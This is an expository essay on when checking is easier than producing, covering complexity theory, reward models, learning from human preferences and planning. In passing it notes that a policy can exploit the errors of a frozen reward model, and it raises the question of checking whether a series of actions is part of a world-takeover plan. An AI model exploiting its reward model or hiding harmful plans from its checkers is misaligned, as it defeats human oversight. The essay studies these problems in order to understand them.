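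How much an inspector learns from finding no flaws depends on how often the inspector notices flaws that are there. Suppose one product in ten has a hidden flaw and the inspector examines 100 products. If the inspector notices only 1% of these flaws, the chance of finding none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so finding none is almost no evidence that flaws are rarer than one in ten. If the inspector notices half of them, the chance of finding none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so finding none is strong evidence that they are rarer than that.

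Christiano suggested several ways to get better evidence. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred. They can also ask people to create hidden flaws deliberately, or work in fields where the truth eventually comes out. If reviewers can't follow someone's reasoning about a vulnerability, for example, that person can still demonstrate it by attacking the system. This works well for software, but less well when failures take decades to appear.

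As indirect evidence, Wentworth said that juries are notoriously unreliable, even though each side's lawyers point out the holes in the other side's case. But as one commenter noted, jurors may also misunderstand the legal criteria or choose to ignore them, so their mistakes don't show that they couldn't follow the arguments.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says he thinks a single hard-to-check property is enough to block the delegation of alignment research to AI, if people's survival depends on that property. He doesn't claim that most important properties are hard to check. φ often requires a candidate to meet several conditions at once, and a verifier who can check only nine out of ten can't confirm that the candidate is good.

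One commenter there noted that checking can be hard without being harder than producing, a distinction both sides had sometimes blurred. A refrigerator's owner may never notice some of its faults, but would find it even harder to build a better one.

### Claims that no flaw exists

Another commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post noticed a problem with asking an AI to point out flaws. Users fix each flaw the AI reports and ask again, until it reports that none are left, which they have no easy way to check. A single example can prove that code has a hole, but proving that it has none requires an argument about every possible input.

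Problems of this kind belong to *coNP*, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Whether a graph has *no* Hamiltonian cycle is one such problem, because such a cycle is a certificate that the answer is no. Another is whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever values its variables take. Trying all four combinations of true and false confirms that "(x and y) or not x or not y" is a tautology. One combination that makes a formula false is enough to show that it isn't a tautology, but the obvious way to confirm that it is one is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, where n is the number of variables.

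Levy (2022) explains that a certificate for a tautology is naturally called a proof, and that NP would equal coNP if every tautology had a proof that could be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers expect NP and coNP to differ. Proving that they do would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, there would be a fast method for answering every question in NP, and the same method would answer the opposite question, so NP and coNP would be the same.

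In software security, hiding a flaw can be much easier than finding it. A program that accepts 20 bytes of input has 256²⁰ possible inputs, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, and a malicious programmer can make it misbehave on just one of them with a single line of code. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 5 × 10²⁹ of hitting that input. Reading the code works much better, but it gives the programmer a reason to disguise the line. Christiano attributes nearly all of the difficulty of checking software to the defender having to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. He and Wentworth agree that writing secure software is easier than verifying that arbitrary software is secure.

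Some claims about plans are even harder to check, because they depend on how other people respond. In chess, a move wins only if the player has a good answer to every reply, then another to every reply to that answer, and so on. If the opponent has 30 possible replies each time, fully checking a plan that covers ten replies means going through 30¹⁰ lines of play, about 6 × 10¹⁴. Finding a winning move isn't much harder than checking one, since a player with 30 legal moves could check each in turn. One commenter suggested that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be a problem of this type. Such problems belong to *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

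### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result far beyond halting. The version for programs in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) states that no method can decide any nontrivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how the code is written. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

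No checker can always tell whether a program will ever display the user's password, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q without showing its output and then displays the password. The new program displays the password exactly when Q halts, so checking it would tell us whether Q halts.

Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as a program that receives another program and an assertion about it, and answers "true" or "don't know". They prove that if a verifier for nontrivial semantic properties is never wrong when it answers "true", it must sometimes answer "don't know" about a true assertion. Christiano's policy of sending back unclear cases has the same limitation, because the user turns down some good programs to avoid approving a bad one.

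They also compare the verifier with an *analyser*, which receives only the program and must produce a correct assertion about it, for example that its output always lies between 1 and 5. An analyser can be turned into an equally powerful verifier by running it and testing whether its assertion implies the one in question. A verifier can be turned into an analyser if there are finitely many possible assertions, by trying the verifier on each and combining the ones it proves. Cousot and colleagues prove that no general conversion exists when there are infinitely many, such as all possible ranges of whole numbers. So for a program that someone else has already written, checking an assertion is never harder, in this sense, than finding one. In Wentworth's example, the producer has an easier job because they also choose the program.

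### One-way functions

A *one-way function* is quick to compute but, for nearly all inputs, practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes, the earlier example of checking being easier than finding, is a well-known candidate. It also makes producing easier than checking when the task is to produce a number with exactly two prime factors. The producer only has to multiply two large primes, but a checker who sees only the product may have to factor it.

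A producer who picks the primes 83 and 97 multiplies them to get 8,051. A verifier who sees only 8,051 has to factor it to check that it is the product of two primes. They can divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will reach 83 on the 23rd attempt. For two 1,000-digit primes, the producer needs about a million single-digit multiplications by the method taught in school, while the verifier would have to try more than 10⁹⁹⁵ primes. Better factoring methods exist, but no published method comes close to handling numbers this large. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but not whether it has two prime factors or three.

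The producer can remove this difficulty with almost no extra work by handing over the two primes as a certificate. The verifier then multiplies them and tests that each is prime. When the claim is that no flaw exists, however, even an honest producer may have no short proof to give.

One commenter on Wentworth's post described a more general way to construct such cases, in which the producer starts with a solution and hides it. The producer picks some random numbers and computes their *hash*, a code that is quick to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. They then lay the numbers along a path through a grid, fill the other cells with more random numbers, and claim that the grid contains a path whose numbers give that hash. The producer knows the claim is true because they put the path there, but a verifier who doesn't know the path has to search for it. The verifier's task is then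 itself a problem in NP, with the path as the certificate. Rerunning the producer's method doesn't help, because a method that uses N random bits can produce up to 2ᴺ different results.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. These reversals therefore rest on an assumption, unlike the halting example, which follows from Turing's proof.

### Many right answers

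Checking a candidate against one's own answer works only when there is a single right answer. When there are many, a candidate may be correct and still differ from the checker's answer. Having many right answers also makes it easier to produce one. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit, although its exact edge may be hard to trace.

Their example is the task of producing two graphs that are not *isomorphic*, meaning that no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. A producer can draw one graph with five edges and another with six. An arbitrary pair may be much harder to judge. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two edges. They are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is connected. Larger non-isomorphic graphs can share many more features.

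Nobody has shown that checking non-isomorphism is NP-hard, although Chandak and colleagues say it is. If it were, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. In 2015 László Babai announced a method for graph isomorphism that runs in only modestly more than polynomial time, far faster than any known method for an NP-complete problem. In practice, programs compare most graphs quickly. The example still shows that producing can be easier than checking, but the gap is much smaller than in the halting example.

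A verifier can also check non-isomorphism in an unusual way, by questioning the producer. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, shows the producer the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a producer with enough computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so the producer can only guess. A producer making a false claim would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After enough correct answers, the verifier can be confident that no relabelling exists, even without seeing a proof.

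Checking can be easy even when there are many right answers. Half of all whole numbers are odd, as Chandak and colleagues point out, and looking at the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is one of them. The difficulty depends on how easy it is to apply the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones. With preferences, too, checking can be harder than producing, since a best option may be easy to find even when two arbitrary options are hard to compare.

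### Answers that anyone can guess

Producing an answer to a yes-or-no question can take no work. Someone who guesses "yes" to "does this graph have a Hamiltonian cycle?" may well be right, but checking a bare "yes" means answering the question from scratch. The gap between finding and checking described by NP appears only if the producer also has to supply the cycle.

Guessing also makes verifiers look better than they are, because there are only two possible verdicts, "correct" and "wrong". Chandak and colleagues describe a grader who can judge 60% of responses and guesses on the other 40%. Half of the guesses are right, so the grader is right 80% of the time.

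They correct for this with a measure called Scott's π:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, calculated from how often the grader's verdicts and the true verdicts are "correct". If half of each set of verdicts are "correct", Pₑ is 0.5. The grader who guesses on 40% of responses then gets π = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, the share of responses they could judge. For a grader who calls every response correct when 70% of them are, Pₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

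### Conditions for each case

The table assumes that the verifier gets only the candidate unless it mentions a certificate.

| Condition | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate is quick to test, but good ones are rare and hard to find | Large | Factoring a product of two large primes |
| Producing and checking are both quick | Small | Naming an odd number |
| The answer contains no evidence, so the verifier has to redo the work | Absent | Counting a formula's satisfying assignments |
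| The answer is a bare "yes" or "no" | Absent, or reversed if the producer guesses | Saying whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle |
| The producer chooses what to build, and the verifier must rule out every flaw | Reversed, unless the verifier can insist on a simple design or a proof | Writing secure software |
| The producer applies a one-way function to a secret | Reversed, unless the producer reveals the secret as a certificate | Making a number with exactly two large prime factors |
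| Right answers are plentiful, but borderline cases are hard | Reversed, unless the verifier can safely send back unclear cases | Writing a program that halts |

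## Why is it easier for users to judge results than to explain how to get them?

The four main ways for a user to specify a task for an AI system are to write a rule for how to act, write a rule for scoring results, demonstrate the task, and judge what the system produces. Each requires the user to know something different. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a useful example because researchers have tried to teach it a backflip in three of these ways.

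### Rules, scores, demonstrations and judgments

A rule for backflips has to specify the force each joint should apply in every position the robot might get into. Being able to do a backflip is little help in writing that rule, because gymnasts don't know what forces their muscles apply and, unlike the robot, they have two legs.

Writing a score is easier, because the robot works out the forces itself. But the user still has to define a good backflip using quantities a computer can measure. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared ways of teaching Hopper to backflip, including a handwritten score that rewarded the robot for doing more backflips in a given time. If a score only counts flips, a robot that lands on its head can score as well as one that lands on its foot. Household tasks are harder to score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues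 point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that it isn't clear how to recognise a clean table or a scrambled egg from a robot's sensor readings. A simple approximate score often rewards behaviour the user doesn't want.

A user who demonstrates a task doesn't have to define anything, but has to be able to do the task or find someone who can. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) adds that a system that only imitates people will rarely do much better than they do. An expert's actions may also give no hint of the idea behind them, such as an analogy with a problem in another field.

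A program can instead use demonstrations to work out what score the person seems to be pursuing, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. But many scores fit the same behaviour. A score of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. The method also assumes that people simply act to get what they want, and acting can be a slow way to communicate. Leike and colleagues note that it is much easier to ask for coffee every morning at 8 than to make it yourself at 8 for several days so that a machine can infer the request.

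Users can ask today's chatbots for what they want in plain words, which takes even less effort than judging results. This works only if the chatbot has already learned what people mean by such requests, and developers teach it this partly by having people judge its responses.

To judge results, a user only has to recognise which is better. Someone judging backflips, for example, doesn't need to know how to do one, what forces it takes or how to define it.

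### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Leike and colleagues propose splitting the training of an AI system into two parts. A reward model learns from the user's feedback *what* to achieve, and a policy then learns *how* to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

The proposal makes two assumptions. The first is that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people learn what others want, and because machine learning has done well with other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", meaning that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If both assumptions hold, a user can train a system to do things that the user can't.

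The second assumption fails for bare yes-or-no questions, though Leike and colleagues expect it to hold once the user also asks for an explanation. It also fails for results that are very technical, such as machine code, or slow to show their effects, such as a new gene released into an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues suggest that AI systems trained on simpler tasks could help the user evaluate these results.

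Separating the reward model from the policy also has practical advantages. The user doesn't have to comment on everything the system does, because the reward model can score the rest. Developers can test the reward model by itself and later use it to train a more capable policy without asking people to repeat their judgments. The reward model may also apply to new situations better than learned behaviour does. If someone rearranges the kitchen, a robot needs different movements to clear the table, but a clear table still looks much the same.

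### Credit assignment

The *credit assignment problem* is that of working out which actions in a long series were responsible for a good or bad result. After a game of Go, for example, it may be hard to tell which of a hundred moves won it.

Suppose a system makes ten decisions, each between two options, and the user says only whether the final result is good. Whether it is good depends only on the third decision. The system makes a few hundred attempts, choosing at random. The user judges the result good whenever the system chose the better option at the third decision, and bad otherwise. At each of the other nine decisions, good verdicts are about equally common whichever option the system chose. The training program can therefore trace the result to the third decision, even if the user doesn't know that decision existed.

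Someone who writes a rule or gives a demonstration must first work out which actions succeed. In some methods, such as TAMER and COACH, the user instead approves or disapproves of individual actions as the system takes them. Leike and colleagues point out that a user could teach a backflip this way without being able to do one. But the user would have to know whether crouching now will help the robot flip a moment later, and foresee any long-term harm an action might do. When users judge only results, reinforcement learning works out how each action affects those results.

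Judging results also leaves room for solutions the user would never have thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program made by DeepMind, played a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A teacher who had to approve each move might well have rejected it, but one who looked only at who won would have counted it as a success.

Learning this way takes many attempts. If all ten decisions had to be right, only one random attempt in 1,024 would succeed, and the program might get only bad verdicts for a long time. A user can help by preferring attempts that came closer to succeeding. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Enduro, a racing game in which a program that acts at random rarely overtakes another car. The people judging the driving tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the system they trained did better than one trained on the game's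 own score.

Learning from results also means bad results have to happen before anyone can judge them. That is harmless in a simulation, but a personal assistant that learned this way might send an email it should never have written.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The study by Christiano and colleagues was the early demonstration that people's judgments could train a modern reinforcement learning system at an affordable price. Three processes run at the same time:

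1. The policy controls the robot, at first more or less at random, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal or say that they can't compare them.
3. The reward model learns to give each moment a number, so that the clip with the higher total tends to be the one that the person preferred.

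If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the reward model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 3 and 2 give 73%. The Elo system similarly converts the difference between two chess players' ratings into a probability of winning. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

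It took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. With the same method, it took 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars.

The researchers gave the feedback for these three behaviours themselves, and could only assess the results by watching them. Better evidence comes from tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid this score from the system during training and used it afterwards to measure performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the real score. For most of these tasks, contractors made the comparisons after reading only a sentence or two about the task, and took three to five seconds on each.

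Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Q*bert, the system never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips are confusing to watch and therefore hard to judge.

The feedback was cheap because it covered less than 1% of what the system did. For an Atari game, people made 5,000 comparisons in about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing time cost about $25. People had to keep judging throughout training, though, because a policy can learn to exploit the errors of a reward model that is no longer being updated.

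Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because the comparisons were more consistent, as the difference between relative and absolute judgments would suggest. They also removed a penalty for large joint forces from the robotics task scores, because a person watching a video can't see forces. No number of comparisons could have taught the system that part of the score.

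### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

Developers can skip the reward model and use human comparisons to adjust the policy directly, making the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The best-known method of this kind is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). The two-stage alternative first trains a reward model on the comparisons. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model ranks them, and the policy learns from the ranking.

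The second method usually works better. This is puzzling because processing data can't add information about where the data came from, and the policy's new answers come with no new human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that reward models and policies can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

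*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* then compared the methods on real language models, which learned to summarise online posts. Both methods used the same human comparisons, starting model and training formula. GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged how often the resulting summaries were better than ones written by people. A later version of the paper, submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, gives the figures for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. After direct training, its summaries were judged better 49.7% of the time. A second round of training on the same comparisons raised this to 52.2%, while a second round using the reward model's rankings of new summaries raised it to 59.3%.

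Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why the two-stage method did better than direct training. It didn't need more training steps, since it also did better with the same number. The number of ranked summaries didn't seem to matter either, because nearly tripling it barely helped. The explanation that fitted best was a verification-generation gap, in which a reward model is simpler than the policy it trains, so it takes fewer examples to learn.

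Learning to judge a path through a maze is easier than learning to find one. A reward model only has to learn that good paths reach the exit without going through a wall. A policy has to learn which way to go from every cell, so in a 20-by-20 maze it needs examples that settle the right direction in up to 400 cells. A set of comparisons can therefore be large enough to train the reward model but far too small to train the policy.

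The first stage therefore tends to find a simple reward model that fits the comparisons, and the second stage finds a policy that scores well under it. This means the developers choose only among policies that are best according to some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies. The help comes from an assumption, built into the first stage, that users' preferences are simple, rather than from any new information about users.

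Reward models of different sizes provide some evidence that this assumption holds for summaries. When a policy with 6.9 billion parameters wrote the summaries, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of several about as well as one with 6.9 billion.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish on tasks where checking is no simpler than producing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks:

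- **A simpler policy.** They limited summaries to two words, so the policy had almost no planning to do. Training with the reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- **A more complicated criterion.** They scored each summary by how many of its words appeared, in order, in a particular summary written by a person, which the model couldn't see. A perfect verifier would have to know that hidden text, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it out. Training with the reward model left the score almost unchanged, at 0.352 compared with 0.354. A second round of direct training raised it to 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

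These results fit the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries may not differ enough in quality for better training to show. In the second task, a reward model that can't learn the criterion will rank summaries badly, and bad rankings wouldn't help the policy no matter how hard it was to write a good summary. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. The models were also small by current standards.

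"Easier" here means only that a program needs fewer examples, while Leike and colleagues meant that a person needs less effort. The two are related in practice, because a person has to judge each example. If Swamy and colleagues are right, developers can get more out of a limited number of judgments by using them to train a verifier first.

A verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator. In an experiment in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a grading model helped choose which attempts at software tasks another model should learn from. The grader could solve 43% of the test tasks itself, and the model being trained could already solve 48%, but the grader's choices still gave that model useful guidance. According to the paper, it helps if the grader has information about the correct solution. Users often lack this information.

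### Wentworth's refrigerator

In all these studies, someone could tell a better result from a worse one. John Wentworth doubts that people can do this reliably for many of the things they care about. In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a commenter asked whether advanced AI would be solving problems outside NP. Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave shopping for a refrigerator as an example.

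He wants the refrigerator that is best for him according to his long-term values. For this to be a problem in NP, he would need a test φ that a refrigerator passes exactly when it is the best one for him. He has no idea how to write such a test, even if it could include a perfect simulation of him. The simulation would show what he says he values and what he would choose, and he thinks neither is the same as his long-term values.

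A certificate, such as a mathematical proof from an AI that one refrigerator was the best for him, wouldn't help either. The proof would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

Another commenter replied that Wentworth was using the word "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is an exact question that a computer could in principle answer. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is a problem in this sense, because anyone can describe a slow way to do it. Nobody can describe even a slow way to find the best refrigerator for Wentworth, because nobody has written down what "best" means. If he had a function that quickly scored any refrigerator, he could easily choose among 40 models in a shop by scoring each one and picking the highest.

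This reply is right that the refrigerator is a case of a missing criterion rather than a hard computation, but it also weakens an argument by Leike and colleagues. They compare the user's verdict to φ and cite the widespread belief that P ≠ NP to support their assumption that evaluating is easier. P ≠ NP concerns tasks that already have an exact test, so it has no bearing on whether a person's verdict is a good substitute for a test that nobody can write.

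A better defence is that people can compare options without a written test. A third commenter observed that people can tell that a chair is comfortable or a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make either. Similarly, 900 comparisons were enough to teach an AI to do a backflip, though nobody had written down φ for it. Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model to learn intentions partly because they expected that some would have no exact definition.

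The other ways of specifying a task don't avoid the problem. Someone who can't say what makes a refrigerator best can't write a rule for scoring refrigerators. If they demonstrate by buying one, they show only the kind of choice that Wentworth distrusts. So judging can be the easiest of the four methods, even if it is unreliable.

A comparison reflects only what the person notices and cares about at the time. Suppose one refrigerator costs $100 less than another but uses $60 more electricity a year. A shopper who looks only at the price will choose it and spend $500 more over ten years. A label showing the running costs would prevent this mistake.

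Some mistakes take longer to discover. Wentworth describes sitting at a desk, noticing only later that his neck was sore, and then having to work out that the screen's position caused it. Someone who tried the desk for a minute in a shop would have liked it. If users waited a month before judging, they would catch the sore neck, and reinforcement learning could in principle trace it to the screen. But each user could then give only 12 judgments a year, while Christiano and colleagues collected 900 in an hour.

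People disagree about how often quick judgments miss something important. Wentworth believes that most of the things in his house have faults he would have paid to avoid if he had known about them. One commenter reported the opposite, saying that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good qualities. Neither had made a systematic count.

Better information and more time wouldn't give Wentworth the test he lacks. A reward model trained on his comparisons learns to predict his choices, and more comparisons would make its predictions more accurate. If his choices differ from his long-term values, the model will still learn to predict the choices.

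## If an AI knew exactly what a user wants, what would be left to solve?

Suppose someone solved Wentworth's problem and gave an AI an exact score u(o) for how good each possible outcome o is by the user's own long-term values. The AI would still have to find the action a that maximizes u(o(a)), where o(a) is the outcome that a leads to. Actions are now the candidates, u is the criterion, and the AI has a verifier that never makes a mistake.

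An AI that knew exactly what a user wants could choose among 40 refrigerators by scoring each one. Most choices are harder, either because there are too many possible actions to score or because the AI doesn't know what each one would lead to.

### Filling ten hours

A user has 10 free hours and three possible activities. Activity A takes 6 hours and is worth 30 to the user. B and C take 5 hours each and are worth 24 each. A natural rule is to start with the activity worth the most per hour. That is A, at 5 per hour compared with 4.8 for B and C. But A leaves only 4 hours, too few for B or C, so the rule produces a plan worth 30. Doing B and C instead fills the 10 hours and is worth 48.

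This is a small case of the *knapsack problem*, in which a hiker wants the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The general problem is NP-hard. Three activities allow only 8 selections, but 40 allow 2⁴⁰, about 10¹². A computer scoring a million selections a second would need 13 days to try them all, and with 60 activities it would need more than 36,000 years.

Scoring one selection takes two short sums, one for the hours and one for the value. Showing that a selection is the best is much harder. Like the claim that a program has no flaw, it is a claim about every alternative. The selection of B and C proves that 48 is achievable, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove that nothing better exists for every such problem.

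This version has a shortcut when the hours are small whole numbers. For each number of hours up to ten, a program can fill in a table with the best value achievable using the first activity, then the first two, and so on. With 40 activities, the table has only 400 entries. The shortcut fails when the limit is very large, because the table needs a column for every value up to the limit.

It also fails when activities affect each other's value. Suppose every activity takes one hour, and the user gets 1 point for each pair in the plan that goes well together, such as a museum and the café next door. A ten-hour plan contains 45 pairs, so a plan worth 45 exists exactly when ten of the activities all go well with one another. Deciding whether ten such activities exist is an instance of the clique problem, which is NP-complete. The table no longer helps, because the value of adding the museum depends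 on which other activities are already in the plan.

People find small knapsack problems hard even when they know every item's value. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight puzzles, with two attempts at each. A screen showed the value and weight of every item and the running totals for the current selection, so they had an exact score throughout. They found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts. Trying the same number of selections at random would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

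Participants tended to start with the items that had the most value for their weight, which is the rule that picks A above. They were also reluctant to remove items they had added early. They succeeded less often on puzzles where they had to choose more items by trial and error before this rule could fill the rest correctly. The ten-hour example requires one such choice, because once someone starts with B, A no longer fits and the rule adds C.

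Of the participants who found the best selection on their first attempt at a puzzle, 31.2% missed it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts take this as a sign that most of them hadn't realised they had found it. Some may have forgotten their answer, but they couldn't have learned from the screen that it was the best, because the exact score for one selection doesn't show how the others would score.

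### Scores for results and values for choices

A *value function* gives the best result still reachable from a given situation. At the start of the ten-hour problem, that value is 48. If the user commits to A, it drops to 30, and if they commit to B, it stays at 48. An AI with an exact value function could plan 40 activities in 40 easy steps, each comparing the value of including one activity with the value of leaving it out.

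The value function depends on what is possible as well as on what the user wants. Suppose C took 6 hours instead of 5. The user's preferences, and therefore u, would be unchanged. But B and C would no longer both fit in the available time, so the value of committing to B would fall from 48 to 24, and A would become the right choice. Working out the value function is generally as hard as finding the best plan.

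*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a value function would help a program that writes text one symbol at a time. Its *process verifier* receives the beginning of a text and accepts it if some continuation would meet a required condition, which makes it a value function for a yes-or-no criterion. In the simplest example, the generator picks each symbol, 0 or 1, at random, and only a string of D zeros is acceptable. The generator has to produce 2ᴰ × D symbols on average if the verifier checks only finished strings, but 2D if it checks after every symbol. For a string of 40 symbols, these averages are about 44 trillion and 80.

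Botta and colleagues also prove that generating an acceptable string can be NP-hard even when checking a finished one is quick. Their proof uses a version of the knapsack problem in which the chosen weights must add up to an exact total. A perfect process verifier would make this easy, just as an oracle made it easy to find a Hamiltonian cycle edge by edge. But building that verifier would mean solving the knapsack problem.

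A language model can learn to score finished answers almost perfectly without being able to write any. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) took pairs of vertex orderings, one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle of a given graph, and trained a billion-parameter model to make the correct ordering more probable and the incorrect one less probable. They used the change in probability as the model's score. On new graphs, the correct ordering scored higher 99.3% of the time. When asked to write a Hamiltonian cycle, the same model never produced one, even for the graphs it had trained on.

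This is possible because the score measures how much training changed an ordering's probability, not how high that probability is. If correct orderings start with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵, training can triple that and still leave almost no chance of producing one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can become a perfect verifier even if this probability grows by no more than a fixed factor. The model in the experiment was small, and a larger one might well find cycles in the same graphs. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to recognize correct orderings without learning to produce them.

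Developers sometimes use a score for finished answers as if it were a value function. In *reward-guided decoding*, a reward model helps to choose each next word while a language model is writing. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this as a way to adapt a model to individual users. In one task, the language model had to title a research abstract as its author had. Reward models that differed by 20 percentage points in their accuracy at picking the author's title led to nearly the same word-overlap scores, between 45.9 and 46.0 out of 100. Without any reward model, the language model scored 48.9 when it was shown a few relevant examples from the same author.

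A reward model that can rank two complete titles may be unable to predict which third word will lead to a good one. Rezk and colleagues give this as a reason for the poor results. The study is limited as evidence about exact scores, because even the best reward models were right only about 85% of the time. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since an abstract can have many good titles. Still, the study shows that a more accurate reward model doesn't automatically lead to better writing.

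### Working out what an action leads to

So far we have assumed that the AI knows the outcome of each plan. In practice it has to predict outcomes, and chance makes this hard even when the goal is simple. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat to hold back the waves, and a quarter of the time if there isn't.

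Someone with time for two actions might dig the moat first and then build. The chance of ending up with a castle is then ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼, or 37.5%. Skipping the moat and trying to build twice gives 1 − (¾)², or about 43.8%. Both plans aim at a castle, so choosing between them means working out the probabilities, without any further thought about what one wants.

With two facts, moat and castle, the world can be in four states, but with 40 yes-or-no facts it can be in about 10¹². Calculating a plan's chance of success may then require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible courses of events. Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given sequence of actions is likely enough to succeed is complete for a class called *PP*. A fast method for PP problems would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any problem in NP. Checking a single plan is therefore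 no longer quick, even though the user's goal is perfectly clear. Finding out whether a good enough plan exists is harder still, as far as anyone knows. They formally describe that task as guessing a plan and then solving a PP problem to check it.

An AI can often avoid the exact calculation by simulating the plan many times. Ten thousand simulations usually give the chance of success to within one percentage point. This works poorly for rare disasters. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, 10,000 simulations have about a 1% chance of including even one case of it. Yet the user may care about that harm more than anything else.

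Hidden facts add a different difficulty. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that a planner with a list of all possible situations, who can always see which one it is in, can find the best policy in polynomial time even when chance affects what happens. If the planner can't see the situation directly, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. For example, a repairer who doesn't know which part of a machine is broken has to choose each step from the results of all the tests so far. After 20 yes-or-no tests there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of results, and each might call for a different next step.

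Planning can be just as hard without chance or hidden facts. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) builds on Tom Bylander's proof that planning is PSPACE-complete in STRIPS, a simple language in which each action has conditions and effects. One reason planning is this hard is that the only plan may be too long to write down. For example, suppose a row of switches starts with all of them off, and the goal is to turn on only the last one. The first switch can be flipped at any time. Any other switch can be flipped only when the one just before it is on and all the ones before that are off. Reaching the goal takes 7 flips with three switches and 1,048,575 with 20.

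### A lock that gives no hints

Suppose a user wants to open a lock with a ten-digit code. The score is 1 if the lock is open and 0 if it is closed. An AI that knows this score perfectly still has 10¹⁰ codes to try. At one per second, finding the right one would take about 160 years on average. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, 100 tries would be enough. The click serves as a value function because it shows whether the digits entered so far can still lead to an open lock.

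In the knapsack problem, the AI has all the information and lacks only computing time, so a proof that P = NP might lead to a fast method. The lock is hard because the AI doesn't have the code, and no amount of computing will reveal it. Botta and colleagues prove a similar result for text. If a language model's behaviour on long strings depends on a hidden code of D − 1 binary digits, any method of finding an acceptable string may need on the order of 2ᴰ⁻¹ attempts.

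*Exploration* means trying things to find out what they lead to. Suppose an AI knows a restaurant that its user would score 7 and sees another that it has never tried. The new one could be worse, but if the AI always books the best restaurant it knows, it may never discover one that the user would score 9. Careful reasoning doesn't always solve this, because an AI that wrongly believes an action would be disastrous has good reason never to try it, and so never learns that the belief is wrong.

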